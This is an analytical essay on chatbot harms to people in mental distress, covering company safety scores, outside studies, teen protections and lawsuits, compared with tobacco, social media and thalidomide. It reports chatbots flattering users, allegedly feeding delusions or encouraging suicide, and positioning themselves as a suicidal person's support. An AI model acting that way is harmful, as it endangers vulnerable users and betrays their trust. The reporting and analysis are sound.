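In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so this came to about 1.2 million people a week, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% seemed unusually attached to the chatbot. These groups overlap, so the figures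 can't be added together.

The 1.2 million are people who appeared to be in distress while using ChatGPT, not people it harmed. In US government surveys, about one adult in twenty reports having seriously considered suicide in the past year, so any service this large will have many suicidal users. The estimate would be the same whether ChatGPT helped all of them or made all of them worse. It also rises with the number of users. OpenAI claimed that ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by September 2026, and at the same rate at least 1.5 million would show these signs each week, even if every reply had become safer.

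The estimate is also uncertain, as OpenAI acknowledged. If its software wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, those mistakes would account for two-thirds of the 0.15%. The software could also miss people who only hint at their plans.

### OpenAI's before-and-after scores

OpenAI's scores for ChatGPT's replies are more relevant to whether the product improved. In more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the retrained GPT-5 behaved as intended 91% of the time, according to OpenAI's automated grading, compared with 77% for the August 2025 version. OpenAI estimated that unsatisfactory replies on this subject also fell by 65% in real use.

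In a sample of 630 replies about suicide and self-harm, clinicians also found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from GPT-4o. OpenAI's announcement gave the relative fall but not the two rates, so the change could have been from 40% to 19% or from 4% to 2%. The clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, which suggests that even experts often disagree about what a good reply looks like.

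These tests probably flatter newer models somewhat. OpenAI builds them around conversations that its existing models handled badly, so a new model can look better simply because it fails on different conversations. That bias can't explain a later decline, though, and one soon appeared. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), published in November, compared three versions of its quicker chat model on a set of difficult conversations. The scores are the share of replies that did not break OpenAI's rules:

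| Subject | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5, October 2025 | GPT-5.1, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal or self-harm intent | 89.3% | 89.3% | 90.9% |
| Requests for self-harm instructions | 85.8% | 94.3% | 95.0% |
| Delusions, psychosis and mania | 25.1% | 94.4% | 88.3% |
| Emotional reliance | 68.8% | 98.6% | 94.5% |

The October retraining greatly improved the model's handling of conversations about delusions, where the August model had failed three-quarters of the time, but the score on suicidal intent did not change. OpenAI's other test had shown a clear improvement on suicide and self-harm, perhaps because it measured whether replies met OpenAI's standards for a good answer, while this one measured only whether they were forbidden.

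GPT-5.1 then reversed some of October's improvements. Its failure rate rose from 5.6% to 11.7% on delusions and from 1.4% to 5.5% on emotional reliance. OpenAI had made the model more conversational, partly in response to people who missed GPT-4o's warmth, and that may have contributed to the increases. Early measurements from real use suggested that the model was possibly worse on emotional reliance but slightly better on mental health, with wide margins of error for both.

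Progress since then has been uneven. OpenAI reported in its GPT-5.6 system card that self-harm scores for successive reasoning models rose from 92.6% (GPT-5.1) to 96.1% (GPT-5.2) and 98.7% (GPT-5.4), then fell to 91.7% (GPT-5.5). The score for the largest GPT-5.6 model was 94.5%. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi also saw no improvement in GPT-5.5's handling of mental health or self-harm.

The same card describes a method that comes closer to measuring real use. OpenAI took past conversations with GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 write a new final reply to each, and counted the new replies that broke OpenAI's rules. It forecast that forbidden replies about mental health would fall from about 0.03% of all replies to 0.02%, or from about 300,000 per billion to 200,000. The method can't show how a conversation would have continued after the new reply.

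OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports improvements over GPT-5.6 on all six of its tests for users under 18, including self-harm and emotional reliance. The new model was also better at detecting danger that became clear only across several messages. OpenAI cautions that the tests use hard cases and don't show how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

### What outside researchers found

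In outside tests too, newer models handled many obvious dangers well. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) turned reported cases of harm into 2,160 simulated crises and tested four models on them. GPT-5 did best. Excluding neutral replies, about 92% of its responses to suicidal users improved the situation. It was weakest at the start of a crisis, when 76% of its replies helped, compared with 93% once the danger was severe. This weakness is serious if the best chance to help comes early.

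All the models have difficulty recognizing indirect signs of suicide risk. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026), a review of this research, describes simulations in which users hinted at suicidal plans through cultural references. GPT-4o acknowledged the risk in 8.3% of its replies. GPT-5 did so five times as often, in 41.7%, but still failed to acknowledge the risk in most replies.

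Newer models are not always safer. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) compared general-purpose models with Ash, a chatbot built for mental-health support. On prompts about suicide and self-harm, 12% of GPT-5's replies were harmful, compared with 44% for GPT-5.1, 29% for GPT-5.2 and 0.4% for Ash. The rise from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 is much larger than any in OpenAI's own results. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable because the prompts and grading differed, but a company's own tests can evidently miss a decline in safety that an outside test detects.

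OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. It later estimated that its newest models stayed more than 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), an outside study of other models, suggests why such tests are necessary. The open models it tested gave safe first replies 85% to 100% of the time, but a safe first reply did not reliably predict how a model would behave later.

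Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, tested how chatbots respond when a suicidal person turns down help. In September 2026 they ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies. In each, the simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, refused outside help whenever the chatbot recommended it, up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history.

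The chatbots recommended help in their first reply in 99.7% of the conversations, but they differed widely in how long they kept recommending it after refusals. Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 refusals, while Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped after the first. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped after one refusal in at least half of their conversations. The researchers could compare older and newer versions of five chatbots, and the newer version stopped sooner in every case. For the two OpenAI chatbots, persistence fell by about half.

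It isn't clear that recommending help more persistently is better. A person who has refused help nine times may stop reading. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most persistent, rarely asked about the user's safety once the subject had changed. The Claude models asked about safety in nearly every reply after a refusal but seldom mentioned outside help again. More worryingly, the chatbots that stopped recommending help tended to present themselves as the person's support instead. When chatbots urged someone to get help, they asked what was stopping them in only 2% of replies, though people trained to respond to a suicidal friend are routinely taught to ask this.

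Nepal and colleagues tested the models directly, without the extra safeguards that consumer apps may add, so ChatGPT itself might do better. Their results still matter for the Raine case, in which OpenAI cites ChatGPT's many referrals to outside help in its defence, and for California's SB 243, which requires such referrals. Almost any current chatbot would pass a test of whether it makes a referral, but the dangerous part of the conversation may come after the user declines it.

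### Posing as teenagers

The most direct outside test of OpenAI's protections for minors comes from Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group. Its researchers tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts in July and early August 2026, then ran the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts when OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* covers more than 4,000 prompts and rates ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for anyone under 18.

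Some protections worked. ChatGPT refused sexual roleplay, and after teen mode launched it more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult. But Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, reports that other crisis advice got worse. For prompts that clinicians judged serious enough to need a crisis resource, ChatGPT named a hotline in 33% of replies before the launch and 23% afterwards. Referrals to a medical or mental-health professional fell from 68% to 58%.

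The teen mode may not have caused that decline. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and any change of model between the two rounds would affect the results. A model change is a plausible explanation because Nepal and colleagues found that newer OpenAI models recommend help less persistently. Teenagers in crisis get the same replies whatever the cause, but anyone trying to fix the problem needs to know what caused it.

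Parental alerts also performed poorly. Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no alert reached the parent. ChatGPT sent two alerts in response to one set of 450 prompts, 251 of which psychiatrists had judged to need a crisis resource, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). The testers received four alerts in all, only on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. They inferred that alerts depend on an account's history. If so, a parent could get no alert when a teenager's first disclosure is also the most serious.

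OpenAI replied that the tests did not accurately reflect how its safeguards work. Linking a parent's account to a teenager's can take several hours while the company verifies the adult, so most of the testing may have finished before the alerts were active. This is a good objection to the results from new accounts, but the institute says some accounts had been linked for more than three hours and still produced no alerts. If the delay explains the missing alerts, families needed to know about it, and OpenAI disclosed it only after the tests.

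The institute takes money from AI companies, including some whose products it assesses, and its parent organisation has campaigned for stricter chatbot laws, so its interests conflict. The institute's before-and-after design is still better than a single round of testing, because it shows whether a product changed as well as whether it failed.

OpenAI published its own figures on the same day. Teenagers used ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day on average, and fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours without stopping, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a summary of a Reuters story. When a break reminder appeared, nearly half of the teenagers paused or ended the chat within five minutes. OpenAI presented this as a sign that the reminders work, but many of these teenagers would have stopped anyway, and the company gave no figure for similar teenagers who saw no reminder. The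 average also doesn't show how much the teenagers most at risk use ChatGPT, such as those who spend hours a day on it, as Adam Raine's parents say he did.

### Age checks and Character.AI's ban

Protections for minors don't help a child whom the company takes for an adult. Common Sense Media's testers opened accounts as adults and, over a week, sent about 1,000 prompts that suggested a much younger user, mentioning puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. Eventually they wrote repeatedly that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but OpenAI's age-prediction system never moved the accounts to the teen version.

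Tests by adults following a script on new accounts don't give an error rate for real teenagers. OpenAI's system also considers how old an account is and when it is used, and the testers may not resemble children in those respects. But a system meant to protect children by default should respond when a user repeatedly claims to be 13.

Any such system has to trade off missing minors against wrongly flagging adults. Suppose that ten million accounts registered to adults include 500,000 that belong to minors, and that the software catches 80% of the minors while wrongly flagging 5% of the adults. It would move 400,000 minors to the teen version and miss 100,000. It would also restrict 475,000 adults, more than the number of minors it caught. A company can reduce complaints from adults by requiring more evidence before it restricts an account, but it will then miss more minors.

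Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors depends on the same kind of estimate. The company could easily cut off users who had given an age under 18. Children who had lied about their age, or who opened a new account as an adult after the ban, were harder to identify. Character.AI does not appear to have published figures on how many of them its checks caught or missed. A fall in the number of declared minors would prove little, since a child who lies about his age drops out of that count but keeps using the app.

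No study seems to have followed the teenagers who lost access, either. Some presumably spent more time with friends or went to bed earlier. Others may have lost something they relied on, as some adults said they had when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. The ban closed one route to harm for the teenagers it reached, but whether they are better off depends partly on what they turned to instead.

### Moving to other products

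A teenager shut out of one chatbot can open another within minutes. In a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 American teenagers, 59% said they used ChatGPT, 23% Google's Gemini and 20% Meta AI, according to Gizmodo's *64% of Teens Say They Use AI Chatbots*. Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily* reports that Pew ran the survey between 25 September and 9 October 2025, so the results describe teenagers' habits shortly before Character.AI's ban. A later survey with the same questions could show whether use of other products had grown, but not whether the new users had come from Character.AI, because chatbot use was rising anyway.

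*Gavalas v. Google*, a wrongful-death suit filed in 2026, makes similar allegations about Gemini. Jonathan Gavalas's father alleges that the chatbot fed his son's delusions and encouraged his suicide. Google has said that Gemini told him it was an AI and referred him to a crisis line many times. The case is not evidence of displacement, because Gavalas was an adult and died in October 2025, before Character.AI's ban took effect.

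Whether switching chatbots harms a user depends on which one they switch to. Gemini 3.7 Flash recommended outside help the most persistently of the 17 chatbots, so a suicidal user who switched to it might hear more about crisis lines. Smaller companion apps are a bigger worry. Many can build on models that anyone can download, and the simulated crises tested three such models and GPT-5. When a user was in early distress, the weakest model improved the situation only 26% of the time, compared with 76% for GPT-5. A small app also gets less attention from journalists and attorneys general, and a plaintiff's lawyer may not think it worth suing.

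### When the harm in the newer lawsuits occurred

Lawsuits against OpenAI have kept increasing since it made these changes, but that doesn't mean the changes failed. Families often sue long after a death, as Juliana Peralta's parents did. The suits filed in November 2025 concern GPT-4o and people harmed before OpenAI's main changes that autumn. Even if the changes had ended all harm immediately, new suits would probably keep arriving into 2027.

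The most informative cases are those where the injury came after the changes, such as the death of Mathias Habib in April 2026. OpenAI had already removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, so any ChatGPT conversations he had in his last few weeks must have been with a newer model. But one death isn't enough to establish whether the changes reduced the danger.

### Benefits that also count

Some people say chatbots have kept them alive. Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024), in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika. Three per cent reported that it had halted their suicidal thoughts. The respondents had chosen the app and kept using it, and anyone who had died after using it could not take part. The survey also had no comparison group, so it cannot show how many would have recovered without the app.

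Experiments support a milder benefit. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. They measured people's feelings after a conversation and over a week, which doesn't show what months of heavy use would do. But the benefit does mean that a safeguard can cause harm as well as prevent it. If a ban stopped ten dangerous conversations but also took away a thousand comforting ones, counting only the dangerous ones would make it look like a clear success.

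### What nobody has measured

No population data link chatbot use to suicide rates, and national totals are unlikely to provide such data. Just under 50,000 people die by suicide in the United States each year. If chatbots had contributed to 200 of those deaths and the companies' changes prevented half of them, the total would fall by 0.2%, which is less than it ordinarily varies from year to year. Tobacco was easier to study because it caused a large share of all lung cancers.

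An experiment would need a very large control group. Suppose a new safeguard halved a harm that affects one user in 100,000 each year. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year, researchers would need about 4.7 million people with the safeguard and as many without it. Only the largest AI companies have that many users. OpenAI already compares randomly chosen groups when it tests new models, but it has used those trials to grade replies. It says the trials are too small to measure even rare bad replies precisely.

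Outsiders can't measure whether the changes reduced harm because they don't have the companies' records. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* lists some of the missing figures, including how many families have linked their accounts, how long alerts take to arrive and how often the system fails to send one. Discovery in the lawsuits may reveal some of these figures, but the conversations in those cases come from people who were harmed or died, so they can't show how many similar users were not harmed.

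A gradual launch is one way to get a control group without denying anyone protection for long. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens to accounts in stages, so for a while only some teenagers had the new protections. Comparing them with the teenagers still waiting would be most informative if OpenAI had chosen at random who went first. OpenAI could compare how often each group had repeated crises or, with consent and strict privacy rules, emergency hospital visits. It does not appear to have published such a comparison.

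## How the correction times compare, and why they differ

The last of the seven steps from harm to remedy is unfinished for both Character.AI and ChatGPT because of the lack of outcome data. Most of the other steps have dates, so we can compare the chatbots with tobacco and social media. For social media and the chatbots, the first column gives an early death that a family blames on the product, though there may have been earlier ones.

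| | First injury | Public evidence of a link | First lawsuit | First product change | First law | First payment or verdict | Measured fall in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tobacco** | Unknown, but well before 1950 | 1950 | 1954 | 1950s (filters) | 1965 (in force 1966) | 1988 (verdict, never paid); 1997–98 (state settlements); 2001 (first smoker paid) | After about 1990, in men's lung cancer deaths |
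| **Social media** | 2020 or earlier | 2021 or earlier | January 2022 | December 2021 (break reminders) | 2022 (California, blocked in court) | March 2026 (verdicts); August 2026 (Meta settlement) | Unfinished |
| **Character.AI** | November 2023 | October 2024 | October 2024 | October 2024 (crisis pop-up); November 2025 (under-18 ban) | May 2025 (New York, in force November) | January 2026 (settlement) | Unfinished |
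| **ChatGPT** | April 2025 or earlier | August 2025 or earlier | August 2025 | April 2025 (rollback); September 2025 (parental controls) | May 2025 (New York, in force November) | Unfinished | Unfinished |

Some of these dates are open to dispute. In *Prepared Written Testimony of Matthew Bergman* (2026), Bergman calls the January 2022 suit over Selena Rodriguez, an 11-year-old from Connecticut, the first product liability claim against a social media company over an injured child. His firm brought that suit, and Insurance Journal's *Mother Sues Meta, Snap Over Social Media ‘Addicted’ Daughter’s Suicide* (2022) noted that it was not the first to blame a young person's suicide on social media. A 2022 California law required online services to consider children's safety in their designs, but a federal judge blocked it before it took effect.

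An early product change is also weak evidence of an early improvement. Instagram introduced its Take a Break feature in December 2021, a month before the Rodriguez suit. At the 2026 trial, the states accused Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, of publicly promoting it when very few teenagers used it, according to OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026). Tobacco companies' early changes may even have prolonged the harm. The US Department of Health and Human Services' *Tobacco Litigation Case Summaries* reports that millions of smokers switched to light cigarettes instead of quitting.

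### The answer depends on the steps

Families sued quickly in all the recent cases. Selena Rodriguez's mother sued six months after her daughter's death, Garcia about eight months after her son's, and the Raines four and a half months after their son's. But some smokers also sued quickly. Edwin Green sued in 1957, the year after doctors diagnosed his lung cancer. Most of the delay in correcting tobacco's harms came before the diagnosis, while the cancer developed, or after the complaint, while the industry fought.

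The delays after the complaint differ far more. Smokers had been suing for ten years when the Surgeon General's report came out in 1964. HHS's *History of Tobacco Product Litigation* says it took another 30 years for the suits to have a deep impact on tobacco control. The 1998 settlement came 44 years after the first suit. Character.AI announced safety features as Garcia's suit became public, ended open-ended chat for minors 13 months after she sued, and agreed to settle a month and a half after that. OpenAI released parental controls 34 days after the Raines sued.

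Legislators also moved faster. The first federal tobacco law came 11 years after the first suit, while New York passed its chatbot law less than seven months after Garcia sued. The time from proposal to law was also shorter. Reformers proposed text warnings for cigarette packs as early as 1957, according to *Warning Labels as a Public Health Intervention*, eight years before Congress acted. California's SB 243 took less than nine months from introduction to signature.

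There is no evidence yet that chatbot cases reach verdicts faster than tobacco cases did, because no jury has decided a chatbot case. Within about six years of the first tobacco suit, the jury in Green's case found that smoking had killed a man, although the company still won. A first chatbot verdict could come as late as 2030 and still match that timing.

Plaintiffs who win a verdict may also wait years for payment or never receive it. Rose Cipollone's family never collected the award to her husband, which Koepp (1988), in *Tobacco's First Loss*, expected to bring many more suits. Grady Carter waited five years for his money while the tobacco company appealed. The social media plaintiffs could face a similar delay. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reported that a Los Angeles judge has refused to overturn the $6 million verdict against Meta and Google, but the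 companies can still appeal.

Settlements have rarely required the final step, a measured fall in harm. Negotiators came close with tobacco. According to HHS's history, a 1998 bill in Congress would have fined tobacco companies up to $2 billion a year if youth smoking did not fall by 30% within five years and 60% within ten. The bill failed, and the states' settlement later that year left the penalties out. Part of Meta's settlement is also conditional, but it depends on what its competitors agree to rather than on a fall in harm.

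### How the starting date changes the ratio

The most dramatic comparison puts tobacco's 44 years beside the fourteen and a half months between Garcia's suit and her settlement. Other choices of steps give very different results:

- From the first suit to the first major settlement, tobacco took about 36 times as long as Character.AI.
- From strong public evidence to a law in force, tobacco took a little over 15 years, from the 1950 studies to January 1966. Chatbots took 31 months, from the Belgian newspaper report of March 2023 to New York's law in November 2025. Tobacco took about six times as long.
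- From a state's lawsuit to a settlement with most of the states, tobacco took 54 months, counting from Mississippi's suit in 1994. Meta took 34 months. Tobacco took about 1.6 times as long.

The first comparison is somewhat imperfect because one side is a deal covering 46 states and the other is a set of confidential agreements with five families. The second depends on whether a death linked to a different company's chatbot should count as a warning to the whole industry.

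The third is probably the fairest test of how quickly the legal system works once the plaintiffs are strong, because in both cases the states had money, large claims and access to internal documents. It is also what many people mean by the comparison. OPB reported that people had likened the social media suits to the tobacco litigation of the 1990s, and *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) also starts with the states' suits of that decade. The recent cases are faster than those of the 1990s, but not ten times faster.

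Even within a single case, the correction time depends on the starting date. Character.AI's ban came 13 months after Garcia sued, but about two years after Juliana Peralta died.

### Why the chatbot cases moved faster

Several features of chatbots could explain why their harms were corrected faster, and four products are too few to separate the effects statistically. Social media shares many of these features, though, so comparing the two can rule out some of them. An explanation that applies equally to Instagram can't account for the difference between Instagram's four and a half years and Character.AI's fourteen months.

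#### Chat logs

Chat logs gave families detailed evidence before any company had to hand over a document. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* finds the recorded messages striking in the Raine, Shamblin and Soelberg cases. Courts can also obtain logs quickly. Bloomberg Law reported that in the 2026 stalking case, the deadline for handing them over was eight days after the suit was filed. The first smokers to sue had no such access to the tobacco companies' files.

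But logs record what a chatbot wrote, and plaintiffs also want to prove what the company's staff knew, which requires internal documents. The ChatGPT families' cases are still at an early stage. Their judge approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers only in August 2026, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The logs therefore explain how families could sue so soon, and probably why the suits attracted so much attention, better than they explain what happens later in court.

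#### The delay between use and injury

Setzer died about ten months after he downloaded Character.AI, and Raine about seven months after he began using ChatGPT regularly. Lung cancer usually takes decades to develop. When the delay is short, parents still remember events clearly and often still have the child's phone. The company is also probably still selling the same product, so a correction can protect current users.

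This explains much of the time between first use and first suit, but little of what came later. By 1954 many smokers already had cancer, so the delay was over for them, but the industry held out for more than 40 years. The delay was also short for social media. Selena Rodriguez's mother alleged that her daughter had struggled with an "extreme addiction" for two years.

#### Software that can change overnight

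OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic update three days after it finished releasing it. No cigarette maker could have done the same, because nobody knew how to make a safe cigarette. Instagram is also software, but Meta did not accept binding limits until more than four years after the Rodriguez suit. Meta then agreed to make the changes "within months", according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), so it could presumably have made most of them years earlier. A company can correct a product quickly if the product is easy to change and the company wants to change it. It can also easily reverse the correction, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

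#### Borrowed legal theories

Bergman spent 25 years representing people with lung cancer and other diseases caused by toxic exposure. He told the Senate that *Lemmon v. Snap* had suggested a "very narrow legal theory" for getting past Section 230, and he founded the Social Media Victims Law Center in November 2021 to use it.

The benefit to later plaintiffs is measurable. A federal judge let the main design claims against social media companies go forward 22 months after the Rodriguez suit was filed, while Garcia's judge let most of her claims proceed after seven months. Part of the difference is that the social media judge was managing a very large group of cases and Garcia's judge had one. The ChatGPT families rely on much the same theory but have no such ruling after 15 months, partly because the court had to organise dozens of suits.

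State officials also borrowed from the social media lawsuits. The eight states sued OpenAI seven weeks after Meta settled, and Bernard and Hendrix found that many of their accusations resembled those against Meta. Counting Florida's case, nine state courts will consider many of the same claims at once. That makes it more likely that at least one court will rule against OpenAI early, though the courts may also disagree.

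#### Young victims

Companies and legislators both protected children first. OpenAI introduced alerts for parents before alerts for adult users, and the strictest chatbot laws apply only to minors.

But tobacco's history suggests that a young victim isn't enough. Sean Marsee died of tongue cancer at 19, after using snuff and chewing tobacco for at least six years, and in 1986 an Oklahoma jury sided with the tobacco company. A group of about 60,000 flight attendants who had never smoked, but had breathed other people's smoke at work, won a settlement in 1997, four years before any smoker collected damages. The companies put $300 million into a research foundation and agreed to support a ban on smoking on flights, according to HHS's history. Two cases can't establish a rule, but these are consistent with the idea that it matters most whether the victim seems to have chosen the risk. A teenager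 who trusted a chatbot for help with homework is less likely than Marsee to be seen as having chosen it.

#### The cost of excluding minors

Fewer than 10% of Character.AI's users said they were minors. If they brought in as much money per person as adults did, the ban put less than a tenth of the company's revenue at risk, and the share was probably smaller because teenagers probably spend less than adults. Tobacco companies had much more to lose. Nearly nine in ten American adults who smoke daily first tried a cigarette by the age of 18, so keeping cigarettes from minors would eventually have lost the industry most of its customers. Giving up an advertisement cost far less. In 1997 R.J. Reynolds dropped its cartoon mascot, Joe Camel, and paid $10 million to settle a suit that accused it of targeting minors.

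The ChatGPT cases fit this explanation too. OpenAI added parental controls within weeks of the Raine suit, but when removing GPT-4o upset paying adults, it restored the model and kept it for another six months.

A company's losses also depend on its rivals. Meta argues that teenagers who meet a restriction on one app move to another. Its settlement therefore becomes stricter if other platforms accept similar terms. The default limit for teenagers will then fall from two hours a day to one, and the overnight block will grow from six hours to nine.

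Penalties have so far been small relative to revenue. Fortune (2026) compared New Mexico's $375 million penalty with Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion, or about $375 million every 16 hours. The guaranteed part of the states' settlement averages about 0.6% of that revenue a year. These sums help explain why Meta could take years to settle and could afford to do so in the end.

#### Willingness to settle

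The biggest difference is that tobacco companies refused to pay, and none of the usual explanations accounts for it. Even in 2003, when Philip Morris paid $2 million over a child burned in a car fire allegedly started by a cigarette, the *Los Angeles Times* called the payment a break from the company's policy. By contrast, Character.AI settled before any trial, and Meta settled with the states eight days into one. In November 2026, Snap settled with two plaintiffs during jury selection, which ended the second Los Angeles trial, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*.

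The tobacco companies had a reason not to settle. Cigarettes injured a large share of the people who used them as intended, so paying one smoker could have invited claims from millions. A chatbot maker that faces a few dozen suits can pay every plaintiff and keep selling the product. If the number of suits against OpenAI grew into the thousands, its incentives would start to resemble Philip Morris's.

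### Tobacco and thalidomide as yardsticks

Tobacco is close to the slowest case available for comparison, so almost any other correction looks fast beside it. The product was addictive, about half of men smoked it, the disease took decades to appear, and the industry conspired to hide the evidence.

Thalidomide is a counterexample, because its maker withdrew it quickly without the help of software. The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling the drug as a sedative in October 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. In mid-November 1961 the paediatrician Widukind Lenz warned the company that the drug seemed to be causing severe malformations in babies. A newspaper reported the suspicion on 26 November, and Grünenthal took the drug off the German market almost at once. The correction time, measured from Lenz's warning, was less than two weeks.

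Births of affected children fell sharply about eight months later, once the pregnancies already exposed to thalidomide had ended. Doctors could see the harm falling less than a year after the warning, but nobody has yet been able to see such a fall for chatbots. The United States tightened its drug laws in October 1962, even though its regulator had never approved thalidomide.

Even this case looks slow when measured from an earlier date. The first known affected child was born in December 1956, almost five years before the withdrawal, and doctors had been reporting nerve damage in adult patients for at least a year before Lenz's warning. By the usual estimates, the drug injured at least 10,000 children worldwide. Compensation took much longer, and Grünenthal did not agree to pay German families until 1970.

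The chatbot companies were slow by thalidomide's standard. Character.AI took 13 months from Garcia's suit to end open-ended chat for minors, and OpenAI took more than five months from the Raine suit to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT. But the thalidomide case was easier to judge. The malformations were so unusual that a cluster of them suggested a common cause, whereas suicide and depression were common long before chatbots existed. Doctors could also prescribe other sedatives, so patients lost little when thalidomide was withdrawn.

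Chatbots are like thalidomide in that injuries follow soon after use, and like tobacco in that it is hard to tell which injuries the product caused. It is therefore reasonable to expect a correction time between the two.

The remedies also differ. Grünenthal withdrew its drug from sale, while most of the recent corrections limit how some people use a product that stays on sale. *You only get like two hours of alcohol* (Ortutay and Grantham-Philips, 2026) quotes a former Meta engineer who compared the settlement's two-hour limit to a daily ration of alcohol or cigarettes. The comparison assumes that any amount of social media is bad for teenagers, which is much less certain than it is for cigarettes. But it is a fair warning against treating a partial limit as equivalent to a withdrawal.

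### Counting users as well as months

A month of delay matters more when more people are using the product. ChatGPT went from 100 million weekly users in November 2023 to more than 800 million in October 2025. An eightfold increase is three doublings, so the number of users doubled about every eight months. If growth is steady:

**users at the end of a delay = users at the start × 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)**

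ChatGPT's first parental controls came about 16 months after GPT-4o launched. With the number of users doubling every eight months, roughly four times as many people were using ChatGPT when the controls arrived.

To count the exposure over the whole delay, it is necessary to add up the users in every month:

**total exposure = users at the start × (doubling time ÷ 0.693) × (2^(delay ÷ doubling time) − 1)**

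If a chatbot starts with 100 million users and keeps growing, a 16-month delay results in about 3.5 billion user-months of exposure, compared with 1.6 billion if the number of users had stayed the same. Two-thirds of the 3.5 billion comes in the last eight months, so a company that halved the delay would prevent that share of the exposure.

The same approach narrows the gap with tobacco. About 50 million American adults smoked for most of the 44 years between the first suit and the 1998 settlement, or about 2.2 billion smoker-years. With 800 million users, ChatGPT would reach that many user-years in less than three years.

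That comparison shows how misleading a count of users can be. Smoking kills about half of the people who never quit, and nothing suggests that ChatGPT is anywhere near as deadly. Exposure measures how many people could be harmed, so estimating the total harm also requires an estimate of the risk to each person.

The formula also assumes that growth continues at the same rate. At that rate, ChatGPT would have grown from 800 million weekly users in October 2025 to about 2.1 billion in September 2026, but OpenAI claimed only somewhat more than a billion. Anyone using the formula to predict the effect of a future delay would have greatly overestimated it.

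Users also differ a great deal. If the danger lies mainly in long, intimate conversations, the number of people having them matters much more than the total number of users, and the two may grow at different rates. Hours spent in such conversations would be a better measure.

Finally, the risk to each user can change during the delay. If the number of users quadruples while improvements cut the risk per user by three-quarters, the same number of people are harmed each month as before. While the number of ChatGPT users was doubling every eight months, OpenAI would have had to halve the risk per user just as often to keep the monthly total from rising.

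## What the lawsuits suggest about other AI harms

Character.AI and OpenAI began changing their chatbots within weeks of the first suits against them, and New York passed a law in under seven months. Anyone who expects society to fix AI's harms as they appear could turn this record into an argument:

1. Companies and legislators corrected the first chatbot harms quickly.
2. Later AI harms will share the features that made quick correction possible.
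3. Companies and legislators will therefore correct later AI harms quickly too.

The first premise is roughly true of product changes and laws, although nobody has yet shown that fewer people are harmed. But the sample is biased toward harms that appear quickly. Researchers and courts could study chatbot deaths this early only because the deaths came to light within months or a few years. If a chatbot released in 2023 is doing damage that will take 20 years to appear, that damage can't be in the sample yet. For the same reason, a 1930 survey of harmful consumer products would probably have missed lung cancer from cigarettes. So the AI harms people have already noticed are probably quicker to correct than the average AI harm.

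The second premise is harder to defend. The chatbot cases had five features that helped:

1. People could see the harm.
2. They could trace it to a particular product.
3. The injured person or a relative was able to sue.
4. The company knew of changes that might help and could afford them.
5. The harm stayed limited until those changes arrived.

A harm that lacks one of these features can still get corrected, since a regulator can act when nobody can sue. But the more of them it lacks, the less anyone can infer about it from the chatbot cases.

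| | Chatbot deaths | Small harms to very many people | Damage by AI agents | Sudden loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Visible** | Usually, after a death | Only in statistics | Sometimes only to the developer | Possibly too late |
| **Traceable** | Partly, through chat logs | Rarely | Yes, if the developer shares its records | Unclear |
| **Someone able to sue** | Yes | Each loss is too small | Yes, once the victim knows | Possibly nobody |
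| **Affordable fix** | Partial ones | Depends on the harm | Partial ones | None known |
| **Limited until fixed** | Yes, for society as a whole | Grows with use | So far | No |

### Small harms to very many people

Cheng and colleagues found that people who discussed a quarrel with a sycophantic chatbot became about 10% less willing to make amends. If that effect lasts outside the laboratory, chatbots could be making a huge number of quarrels slightly worse. Someone who lost a friend this way could hardly prove that a more candid chatbot would have saved the friendship.

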